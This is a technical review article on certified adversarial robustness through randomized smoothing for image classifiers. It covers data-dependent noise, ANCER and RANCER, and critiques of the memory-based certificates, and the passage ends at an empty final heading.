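# Certified robustness via randomized smoothing in the work of Philip Torr, Adel Bibi and co-authors

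## What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an image cannot change the label a classifier gives it. The method classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common label. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change that provably does not affect the label. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers at the University of Oxford and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia extended the method in several ways. The two main papers are *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020), on choosing the noise separately for each image, and *DeformRS* (2021), on rotations and other deformations. Motasem Alfarra of KAUST and Adel Bibi of Oxford were equal first contributors to both, and Philip Torr of Oxford and Bernard Ghanem of KAUST were co-authors.

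### Adversarial examples and certification

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier would normally label correctly, altered by a perturbation designed to make it fail. The perturbation is often too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences, and tested most of them by running known attacks and counting how often the network still gave the right label. Such a test shows only that those attacks failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on an accidental distortion of the network's gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the output. Most attacks follow the gradient, so the distortion stopped them, but the adversarial examples still existed and a better search method could find them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando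 and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

Certification replaces testing with a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind and size changes the label. One family of methods analyses the network itself. Exact verifiers use logic solvers or integer programming to determine whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, but as of 2019 nobody had run them on networks of more than about 100,000 activations. Relaxed verifiers compute an outer bound on the network's possible outputs, for instance layer by layer. They work on larger networks but sometimes fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) observed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that neither kind had worked on networks big enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs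 in a thousand classes.

Randomized smoothing, the other family, treats the network as a black box. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) gave the first guarantee of this type in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They adapted differential privacy, a theory of how much noise it takes to hide one person's record in a database, by treating pixels as records. Their certified radius was smaller than necessary. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the available information supports, and the Oxford and KAUST papers build on their result.

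### The radius and where it comes from

Call the ordinary network f, the base classifier. For each label c it gives an image x a score f_c(x) between 0 and 1. (Cohen and colleagues use votes: the score is 1 for the label the network picks and 0 for the rest.) The smoothed classifier g averages these scores over noise:

g_c(x) = E[ f_c(x + ε) ], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here E is the average over all draws of ε, and N(0, σ²I) means that every pixel value receives its own independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average. Write pA for that highest average and pB for the runner-up's. Then the label stays the same for every perturbation δ shorter than

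R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Length here means Euclidean (ℓ2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

The quickest derivation uses the fact that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(g_c(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, and Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved this independently.

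To see why, suppose the average score for some label is p at x, and x then moves a distance t in a given direction. The average falls most if the base classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, scoring 1 behind the boundary and 0 ahead of it. The average is then the share of the Gaussian cloud behind the boundary, which falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ) after the move. On the Φ⁻¹ scale this is a drop of exactly t/σ, the largest that any base classifier can produce.

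The rest is bookkeeping. After a perturbation δ of length ‖δ‖, the leader has lost at most ‖δ‖/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale and any rival has gained at most the same:

Φ⁻¹(g_A(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ

Φ⁻¹(g_B(x + δ)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ

Another class can become as probable as the top class only if 2‖δ‖/σ is at least Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB). Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R, which is set by the runner-up class because its lower bound on ‖δ‖ is the smallest.

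Applying Φ⁻¹ to the average g_c allows larger certified radii. The plain average is also Lipschitz, with constant √(2/π)/σ, but a radius built on that bound can never exceed about 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, the radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.2, it would be 0.42. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, its typical length on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture in three colours is about 194. This is why the base classifier has to train on noisy images. A classifier trained only on clean pictures will usually fail to recognise the noisy copies,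 leaving no clear majority from which to compute a radius.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula is tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB has a smoothed label that the perturbation changes. No larger radius can therefore be certified from pA and pB alone. A particular network may still be much more robust than its certificate indicates. The same paper constructs a case where the smoothed label is the same for every input, yet the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

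### Estimating the vote by sampling

Cohen and colleagues estimate pA because it can't be calculated exactly for a neural network, and both Oxford and KAUST papers use their procedure with the same settings. The procedure first runs 100 noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and takes the most common label as its guess for A. Then it draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that label, and computes a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. It needs fresh copies because the label was chosen for being the most common in the first batch, so its share of that batch tends to overstate pA. If the lower bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the label and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

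The procedure does not estimate the runner-up's probability separately. It sets pB = 1 − pA, the worst case in which a single rival class has all the remaining probability, and this shortens the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Little is usually lost, because Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining probability usually does go to one class. More is lost when it is split among several classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the short formula cannot certify any radius when pA is below one half, whereas the full formula sometimes can. For example, pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2 at σ = 0.5 give a radius of about 0.15.

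Sampling also limits the certified radius. Suppose all n copies in the second batch receive the same label. If the true probability were p, a unanimous result would have probability pⁿ, so the lowest p that a test at level 0.001 would not reject is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 that is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, so no image can get a certified radius above 3.81σ, however robust the classifier is around it. With σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.91, so a radius of 2 cannot be certified. Increasing n to a million would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

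Certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture, and they certified 500 of the 50,000 test pictures. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting the radius without most of the sampling, estimates that certifying all 50,000 with the full sampling would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius R, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. At R = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show both the ceiling and the trade-off that σ controls.

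| σ | Ceiling (3.81σ) | At radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

Low noise keeps ordinary accuracy high but certifies only small radii. Heavy noise certifies larger radii but loses more than a third of the correct answers even without an attack. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, with ordinary accuracy of 67%. The maximum radius each noise level can certify is also useful for checking published numbers. The summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 for σ = 0.5, which cannot be right because that radius exceeds the maximum. Their appendix lists 0% there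 and gives 19% for σ = 1. The three fixed-noise baselines of Alfarra and colleagues are consistent with the limit. On CIFAR-10, with σ no higher than 0.5, the best of them reaches a certified accuracy of 7.5% at radius 1.75, and all three drop to zero at radius 2.

*MACER* (Zhai et al., 2020) introduced a second measure, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so it summarizes the whole curve in one number.

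A gain in ACR is weak evidence of progress unless certified accuracy at particular radii rises with it. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. For example, a classifier that labels every image a cat is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its votes are always unanimous, so each correct image gets the maximum radius of 3.81σ. At σ = 2 its ACR is 0.76, higher than the 0.591 that Alfarra and colleagues measured for the method of Cohen and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also found that training methods that raise ACR consistently reduce robustness on hard images. They reached the best ACR on CIFAR-10 with techniques that included discarding hard images.

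### What the guarantee leaves out

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base network may be as easy to fool as before, so anyone who wants the protection has to classify every image by a vote over noisy copies. Prediction takes much less compute than certification. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy and 12% abstentions. But an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can still push the vote close to even and make the system abstain, which would be harmful in some uses.

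Each certificate is also statistical and may be false with probability up to 0.001. Across the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most ten, which is negligible for comparing methods.

A larger gap is that R depends only on how decisive the vote is. Alfarra and colleagues point out that the formula holds whether or not the winning label is correct, so a confidently misclassified image can have a large radius. Certified accuracy therefore also requires the label to be correct.

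The proof also covers only perturbations that are added to the pixel values and have a small Euclidean length. The guarantee can be converted to some other measures of size, with some loss. On CIFAR-10, for example, Salman and colleagues turned a Euclidean radius of 0.435 into a guarantee against changing every pixel value by up to 2/255. But a slight rotation of the camera moves the whole picture across the pixel grid, and the resulting change in pixel values can be far larger than any certified radius. Covering such deformations requires a different kind of noise.

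Finally, the certificate guarantees the label but not the confidence. Smoothing by votes discards confidence scores, and Kumar and colleagues (2020) remark in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a noisy copy the network labels with 51% confidence therefore counts as much as one at 99%. They averaged the confidence scores instead and proved limits on how far a bounded perturbation can shift the average.

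*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, including Torr and Bibi, 2024) extends certification from single images to a whole test set. A classifier is well calibrated if, say, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A hospital might rely on that when deciding which scans to pass to a doctor. Emde and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, lowering its confidence in the true label without changing any of its predicted labels. Accuracy stayed the same, but the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 3.70% to 47.23%.

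The remedy from Emde and colleagues combines the certified labels with the limits on confidence. Within the certified radius, an attacker cannot change which answers are right, so the most harmful attack on the Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and correctness) lowers confidence as far as possible on right answers and raises it as far as possible on wrong ones. This gives an exact formula for the worst case. Calibration error is harder to bound because its usual estimate sorts answers into bins by confidence, and an attacker can also move answers between bins. They search numerically for the worst arrangement, but the search may miss the true maximum, so the result is an estimate, which they label approximate, rather than a proven bound. Training against these attacks lowered the estimate on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 from 56.36% to 47.08%, which still leaves the confidence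 scores close to useless under attack. On ImageNet the improvement was only one or two percentage points. *CalCErt* (2026) has since extended the idea to medical images, with bounds for each confidence bin that were usable across eleven classification tasks in its experiments.

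## Choosing the noise separately for each input

### Why one noise level is a poor compromise

The best σ for an image depends on the distance to the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) and on the boundary's shape. If the boundary is flat and at distance 1, the share of noisy copies on the image's own side is pA = Φ(1/σ), and R = σΦ⁻¹(pA) gives a radius of exactly 1 for every σ. In practice, however, pA is estimated from a finite sample, so the certified radius does depend on σ. At σ = 0.12 the boundary is more than eight standard deviations away, all 100,000 copies get the same label, and the ceiling of 3.81σ limits the certified radius to 0.46. At σ = 0.5 about 2.3% of the copies cross the boundary, which is enough to estimate pA well, and the certified radius is about 0.99.

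Large noise can cause errors where the decision boundary curves around the image. Suppose the inputs lie in a plane, and the base classifier gives label 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and label 0 outside it. A noisy copy of an image at the centre stays inside the circle with probability 1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)), which is 0.9997 at σ = 0.25 and 0.86 at σ = 0.5. Above σ ≈ 0.85, this probability drops below one half, and the smoothed classifier gives the centre the wrong label.

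This shrinking affects some real classes more than others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, found that the σ that gives the largest certified radius under one fixed network varies widely across CIFAR-10 test images.

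### The algorithm

Alfarra and colleagues choose σ for each image x by maximizing the radius formula itself, with the network's weights held fixed:

σ*(x) = argmax over σ of (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(E[f_A(x + ε)]) − Φ⁻¹(max over c ≠ A of E[f_c(x + ε)])), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Here A is the label the smoothed classifier gives at a starting noise level σ₀. Because σ₀ is one of the candidates, the exact solution gives a radius at least as large as σ₀ does.

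Finding the maximum by gradient ascent requires the derivative of the radius with respect to σ. But ε is drawn from a distribution that depends on σ, and derivatives estimated through a changing distribution have high variance. Writing ε = σε̂, where ε̂ is standard Gaussian noise that does not depend on σ, avoids this problem. For a given ε̂, the noisy copy x + σε̂ changes smoothly with σ, so the derivative can be computed through the network with the chain rule. This works only with scores between 0 and 1, since a tiny change in σ does not change a vote.

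The procedure for one image is:

1. Start at σ₀, the noise level used to train the network.
2. Draw n standard Gaussian samples, multiply them by the current σ, add them to the image and average the network's scores.
3. Compute the radius from the two highest averages, and its derivative.
4. Add 0.0001 times the derivative to σ, and return to step 2 until K steps are done.

The usual certification then runs at the final σ, with fresh noise. In most experiments n is 1, and 100 steps of the search take 200 passes through the network, compared with more than 100,000 for the certification. Choosing σ separately for each image breaks the assumption that neighbouring images share the same σ, so the paper adds memory-based certification.

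The same search can run during training. For every batch, the algorithm updates each image's σ, then trains the network on the images with noise of that strength added. Each image's σ carries over to the next epoch (pass through the data). On CIFAR-10, Alfarra and colleagues trained with fixed noise for 50 epochs, then ran one search step per image in each of the remaining 150. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned existing networks for 30 epochs.

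### What the results show

The experiments start from three training methods for the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images. SmoothAdv, from Salman and colleagues, trains on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. MACER trains the network to have a larger certified radius. The table gives certified accuracy in percent with fixed noise, with per-image noise at certification only, and with per-image noise in both training and certification.

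| Data and training | Radius 0.5: fixed | Certification only | Training too | Radius 1: fixed | Certification only | Training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 40.1 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 20.2 | 27.6 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 46.7 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 43.6 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 49.0 | 53.6 | 58.4 | 37.4 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
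| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 54.6 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 42.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 |

Most of the gain comes without retraining. Ordinary accuracy drops only slightly. The largest drop, from 79.9% to 77.2%, is on CIFAR-10 with Cohen and colleagues' training, and training with per-image noise recovers it.

The abstract reports improvements over the strongest baseline at radius 0.5 of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, but the tables do not support these figures. SmoothAdv is the strongest baseline on both datasets, and the improvement over it is 6.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The relative gains, 13% and 8%, do not match the abstract either. The 9 matches the gain over MACER on CIFAR-10, but MACER is a weaker baseline than SmoothAdv there, and no ImageNet comparison at radius 0.5 gives a figure of 6.

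Each entry is also the best result for that radius over several training noise levels and, for the per-image method, over several values of K. No single classifier achieves a whole row. Someone deploying the system would have to pick one setting and accept lower numbers at most radii. Choosing the best K as well gives the per-image method a slight advantage over the baseline.

The CIFAR-10 baseline is weaker than it needed to be at large radii because its fixed noise levels stop at σ = 0.5. With Cohen and colleagues' training, per-image noise certifies at most 8.8% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 7.3% for fixed noise. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 14% at that radius with a fixed σ of 1, though they used a different, deeper network. The gains at radii between 0.25 and 1 are more convincing.

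### Objections to the optimiser

Súkeník and colleagues doubt that the search finds a good σ. Their first objection is that n = 1 gives the gradient an extremely high variance. The published code shows another problem with n = 1. The objective was supposed to hold the label A fixed, but step 3 takes the two highest scores whatever their labels are. With n = 1, these scores come from a single noisy copy, so a copy that the network confidently mislabels raises σ just as much as one that it labels correctly.

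They also object that the description of the method omits a step in the code, which clamps every score to the range 0.02 to 0.98 before applying Φ⁻¹ to avoid infinite values. This keeps Φ⁻¹(pA) from exceeding 2.05 during the search, although it can reach 3.81 in certification. The search therefore underestimates the radius at small noise levels and raises σ until confidence falls to about 0.98. This helps in the flat-boundary example. The exact radius there is 1 for every σ, so the stated objective gives no reason to move from σ = 0.12, but the clamped objective raises σ to about 0.49, where sampling works well. The clamp may be responsible for a good part of the method's success, which makes its omission from the text a bigger problem.

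The most serious objection is that the objective usually has no maximum. If one label covers most of the space, enough noise makes that label win everywhere, and the radius then grows with σ without limit. In the circle example, σ = 5 gives the centre the wrong label with a radius of about 10, although the true boundary is at distance 1. If the wrong label already leads at the starting σ, the search will move towards larger values of σ. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that K does more than set the precision of the search, because stopping early keeps σ reasonable. The small step size is consistent with this. For an image that the network labels confidently, each step raises σ by about 0.0002, so 100 steps raise it by only 0.02.

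As evidence for their optimiser, Alfarra and colleagues report that certified accuracy rose consistently as they increased K, particularly at large radii. They also compared the search at K = 100 with a grid search that used the same amount of computation, with 200 evaluations across values of σ between 0 and 1. The grid search did worse even than fixed noise. This comparison is weak evidence, because a grid search that tests each σ on one to ten noisy copies will often select a large σ by chance, while the gradient search can barely move from the noise level used in training. A grid of a few values near σ₀, with hundreds of copies each, would have been a harder test. Still, the small changes in ordinary accuracy suggest that runaway noise was rare at the values of K they used. The gradient search improves on fixed noise in practice, but there is no evidence that it comes close to the best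 σ.

### Ellipsoids in place of balls

A ball can be no larger than the distance to the nearest boundary, even if the image could move much further in every other direction. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, a paper that also has Torr and Bibi among its authors, give each pixel value its own noise level σᵢ as well as optimising the noise for each image. The certificate follows from the earlier one by a change of units. Dividing every coordinate by its σᵢ turns the noise into a standard Gaussian, to which the ordinary theorem applies. Translated back, the label stays the same for every perturbation δ with

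√(Σᵢ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ r, where r = ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This region is an ellipsoid that extends a distance σᵢr along axis i. The radius of the largest ball inside it is r times the smallest σᵢ. To compare ellipsoids by volume, Eiras and colleagues define the proxy radius as r(σ₁σ₂…σₙ)^(1/n), where n is now the number of pixel values. A ball with the proxy radius has the same volume as the ellipsoid.

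For an input with two pixel values, σ = (0.1, 0.4) and r = 2, the ellipse extends 0.2 from its center along one axis and 0.8 along the other. The largest ball it contains has radius 0.2, while its proxy radius is 2 × √0.04 = 0.4. A perturbation of length 0.3 along the short axis can therefore change the label, even though it is shorter than the proxy radius. The proxy radius measures the ellipse's size but does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can choose the direction.

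ANCER maximizes the proxy radius while requiring the ellipsoid to contain the ball found by the per-image search of Alfarra and colleagues. It starts from that search's σ and takes 100 steps with 100 noisy copies per step, so the objection to single-copy gradients is weaker here. The next table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.5, using the largest ball inside each ellipsoid, and the averages over the test set.

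| Data and training | Fixed σ | Per-image σ | ANCER | ACR: fixed | ACR: per-image | ACR: ANCER | Mean proxy radius: ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | 51% | 62% | 77% | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 55% | 63% | 73% | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 59% | 66% | 67% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | 56% | 59% | 70% | 1.10 | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.98 |
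| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 59% | 62% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.81 | 1.97 |

Even the baselines are well above those of Alfarra and colleagues (51% against 40.1% in the first row), so results can be safely compared only within one paper's table. In this table, stretching the certified region surprisingly also enlarges the ball inside it. Part of the reason may be that ANCER was optimised more carefully than the per-image baseline. With MACER training, however, ANCER certifies 34% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1, compared with 37% for fixed noise.

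A certified region can also grow in volume with almost no gain in worst-case protection. Eiras and colleagues tested a version for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes (ℓ1 length), using uniform instead of Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, the mean proxy radius rose from 0.73 to 1.51 but the average certified radius only from 0.729 to 0.730, because the extra volume lay in directions that a worst-case attacker would avoid.

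ANCER's ellipsoids can stretch only along the pixel axes. *RANCER*, by Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues including Torr and Bibi, allows them to rotate, so that the long directions can be patterns across many pixels. Searching over all rotations takes too much computation, because a rotation of a CIFAR-10 image is a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers. RANCER therefore takes the directions from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the network's loss curves around the image, and optimises only the amount of noise along each. To justify this choice, the paper describes the direction of highest curvature as the least robust one, but in its two-dimensional illustration this is the safe direction in which the region can grow.

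On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 75% with ANCER to 81% at radius 0.25 (the text gives 82%), and from 43% to 48% at radius 0.5. Certification took 19.1 seconds per image, 2.5 times as long as ANCER. Memory is the harder limit, since memory-based certification has to store every image's rotation. At four bytes per number, each rotation takes 38 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 image and about 90 gigabytes for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image. In the same experiments, per-image noise from the original search certified only 38% at radius 0.25, compared with 56% for fixed noise. That reversal fits the complaint that the search is sensitive to how it is set up.

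### Where certified accuracy stands

Since 2022 the largest gains have come from better base classifiers. Denoised smoothing passes each noisy input through a denoiser before classifying it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form a base classifier. For the denoiser, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. They matched the model's noise setting to σ and denoised in a single step, after which an ordinary pretrained classifier can label the result.

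The denoised picture still differs from the clean one by an error proportional to σ, and this error misleads a classifier that has only seen clean pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look for the noise whose denoised result confuses the classifier most, and fine-tune the classifier on those cases. Their ImageNet results, in percent, are:

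| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, pretrained classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5 in 2019. The new figures were measured on only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four or five points, which makes the ranking of the last two methods less certain. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images and a much smaller classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8% at radius 0.5, slightly below the 63.4% published for SmoothAdv in 2019. At radius 1, however, they certify 46.6%, compared with SmoothAdv's 39.6%.

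ANCER's 61% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 on ImageNet is higher than any of these results, and it uses a plain network from 2019 with no diffusion model. It belongs in the same ranking only if one accepts memory-based certification.

Sun, Mao and Vechev avoid the memory by using a separate smoothed classifier, which picks σ from a short list and certifies that the choice stays the same within some distance of the image. The final radius is the smaller of that distance and the usual radius. On ImageNet this certifies 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, compared with 55.8% and 41.0% for Multiscale, the best earlier per-input method in their comparison. But in the same table, plain diffusion denoising with a fixed σ of 0.5 reaches 64.4% and 52.4%. It beats their method up to radius 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 beats it at radius 2. The benefit of choosing σ per image is therefore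 more modest than the earlier tables suggested. One classifier covers the whole range of radii, but this takes about 60% more computing time.

### Average certified radius as a measure

Much of the reported progress, including the gains from per-image noise, is measured by average certified radius (ACR). As noted earlier, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed that a trivial classifier can have a large ACR, which they traced to the shape of Φ⁻¹. At σ = 1, raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image increases its radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to the average as raising pA from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. Images with pA below one half add nothing, so a training method can neglect them without lowering its ACR.

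The ranking by ACR also depends on how many noisy copies the evaluation uses. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always gives the same label and is right half the time, while the other has pA = 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the other has the higher ACR with 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the constant classifier is ahead again from 200 copies on. Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers from the leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customised their model and claimed the best results. Seven of the ten based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

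This criticism applies less to data-dependent smoothing than to most methods, because its certified accuracy also rises at nearly every radius. Its ACR values still need careful reading. Adding per-image noise to Cohen and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy at every listed radius up to 2, but ACR fell from 0.784 to 0.764. The 0.784 cannot describe any single classifier in that row, because the row's accuracies allow an area under the curve, and so an ACR, of at most about 0.72. It was most likely computed from each image's largest radius over several settings.

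Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of pA over the test set instead of ACR. If the noise is fixed, readers can use this distribution to calculate certified accuracy at any radius and for any number of copies. With per-image noise, a paper would have to publish both pA and σ for every image, because the same pA gives a different radius at each σ.

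## Whether the guarantee holds when the noise varies

### The gap in the proof

The proof of the standard certificate assumes the same noise level at an image x and at every perturbed image x + δ. Data-dependent smoothing breaks this assumption because it picks σ*(x) for the original image, then runs the search again for the perturbed image and may pick a different σ. The certificate for x therefore holds for a classifier that smooths with σ*(x) everywhere, but the prediction at x + δ may come from a different classifier. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) describes the same problem in other methods whose noise depends on the input.

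Súkeník and colleagues use the earlier circle example to show that the certificate can fail. In it, the base classifier answers 1 inside the unit disc around the origin and 0 outside. At (50, 0), label 0 is more likely, so the search keeps raising σ until it runs out of steps. Suppose it stops at σ = 20. About 5.5 in 100,000 noisy copies then land in the disc, which makes pA = 0.999945 and the radius 20 × 3.87 ≈ 77. The ball of this radius around (50, 0) contains the origin, which is 50 away. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 lowers σ, because the radius there shrinks as σ grows. The smoothed classifier therefore answers 1 at the origin, although the certificate at (50, 0) guarantees 0 there.

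Súkeník and colleagues concede that the example is a bit extreme, but the guarantee also fails at ordinary noise levels. At (3, 0) with σ = 1, about 1.1% of the noisy copies land in the disc and the certified radius is 2.3. The certified ball includes (0.8, 0), where σ = 0.25 gives label 1. Both values of σ are within the range that Alfarra and colleagues used on ImageNet.

### The memory-based repair

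The first version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* appeared in December 2020. A later version acknowledges the gap and closes it with a memory. The system stores every image it has certified, together with its label and its ball. For a new image it computes a label and a ball in the usual way, then compares them with each stored ball that overlaps the new one:

- If the labels agree, the system stores the new image unchanged.
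- If the labels differ and the new image lies inside the stored ball, the new image takes the stored label, and its ball shrinks until it fits inside the stored one.
- If the labels differ and the new image lies outside the stored ball, it keeps its own label, and its ball shrinks until the two no longer overlap.

Balls with different labels therefore never overlap, and every later image inside a stored ball gets that ball's label, so no later answer can contradict an earlier certificate.

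In the disc example, the result depends on which point arrives first. The origin's own ball, at σ = 0.25, has radius 0.85.

| Order of arrival | Result at (50, 0) | Result at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0) first | label 0, radius 77 | label 0, radius 0.85 |
| Origin first | label 0, radius 49.15 | label 1, radius 0.85 |

In the first order, the origin falls inside a stored ball and must take that ball's label. In the second, the origin keeps label 1, and the radius of the ball around (50, 0) shrinks to 50 − 0.85.

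### What the memory costs

Súkeník and colleagues point out that this lets an attacker who controls the order of the images influence the answers. Submitting (50, 0) first is enough to change the label at the origin. They argue that a fair comparison would report the worst certified accuracy over all orderings of the test set.

Order matters even more in deployment, where the system normally receives the attacker's altered image but not the clean original. With a fixed σ, the certificate holds whether or not anyone has submitted the original. The memory, however, protects an image only after the system has stored it. If the memory is empty, an attacker who moves (3, 0) to (0.8, 0) gets label 1, even though a benchmark would report a radius of 2.3 for (3, 0).

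The guarantee also holds only among devices that share one memory. If two phones run the same classifier with separate memories, one phone may give a different answer inside a ball that the other has certified. A restart has the same effect. Súkeník and colleagues make this point about a similar 2021 method by Wang and co-authors, which stores regions of constant noise. In their example, a face-recognition camera at the entrance to a secure building could never restart without exposing its earlier predictions to attack. Eiras and colleagues, whose ANCER relies on the same kind of memory, recommend clearing it whenever the operator updates the model. This loses no valid certificates, since a new network invalidates the old ones anyway, but it does not help with restarts between updates.

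The storage needed grows with every image. At one byte per pixel value, a million 224 by 224 colour images take about 150 gigabytes, and a car camera recording 30 frames a second produces a million images in a little over nine hours.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that their results come "at a high cost". A system with a memory must compute a certified region for every image it classifies, so prediction takes as long as certification. On their hardware, this takes 136 seconds per ImageNet image with per-image noise and 147 seconds with ANCER. Alfarra and colleagues call the added time negligible relative to the gains, but they measure it against the 109.5 seconds that certification takes at a fixed σ, not against the much shorter time a plain prediction takes.

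Comparing against the stored balls also takes time proportional to their number. Eiras and colleagues suggest search trees to speed it up, though such trees usually lose most of their advantage in thousands of dimensions. They consider ANCER suited to offline use, where response time is not critical. They found a few overlapping regions in their experiments and report results in which the system abstains whenever two regions overlap.

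### Whether the memory would approve any radius

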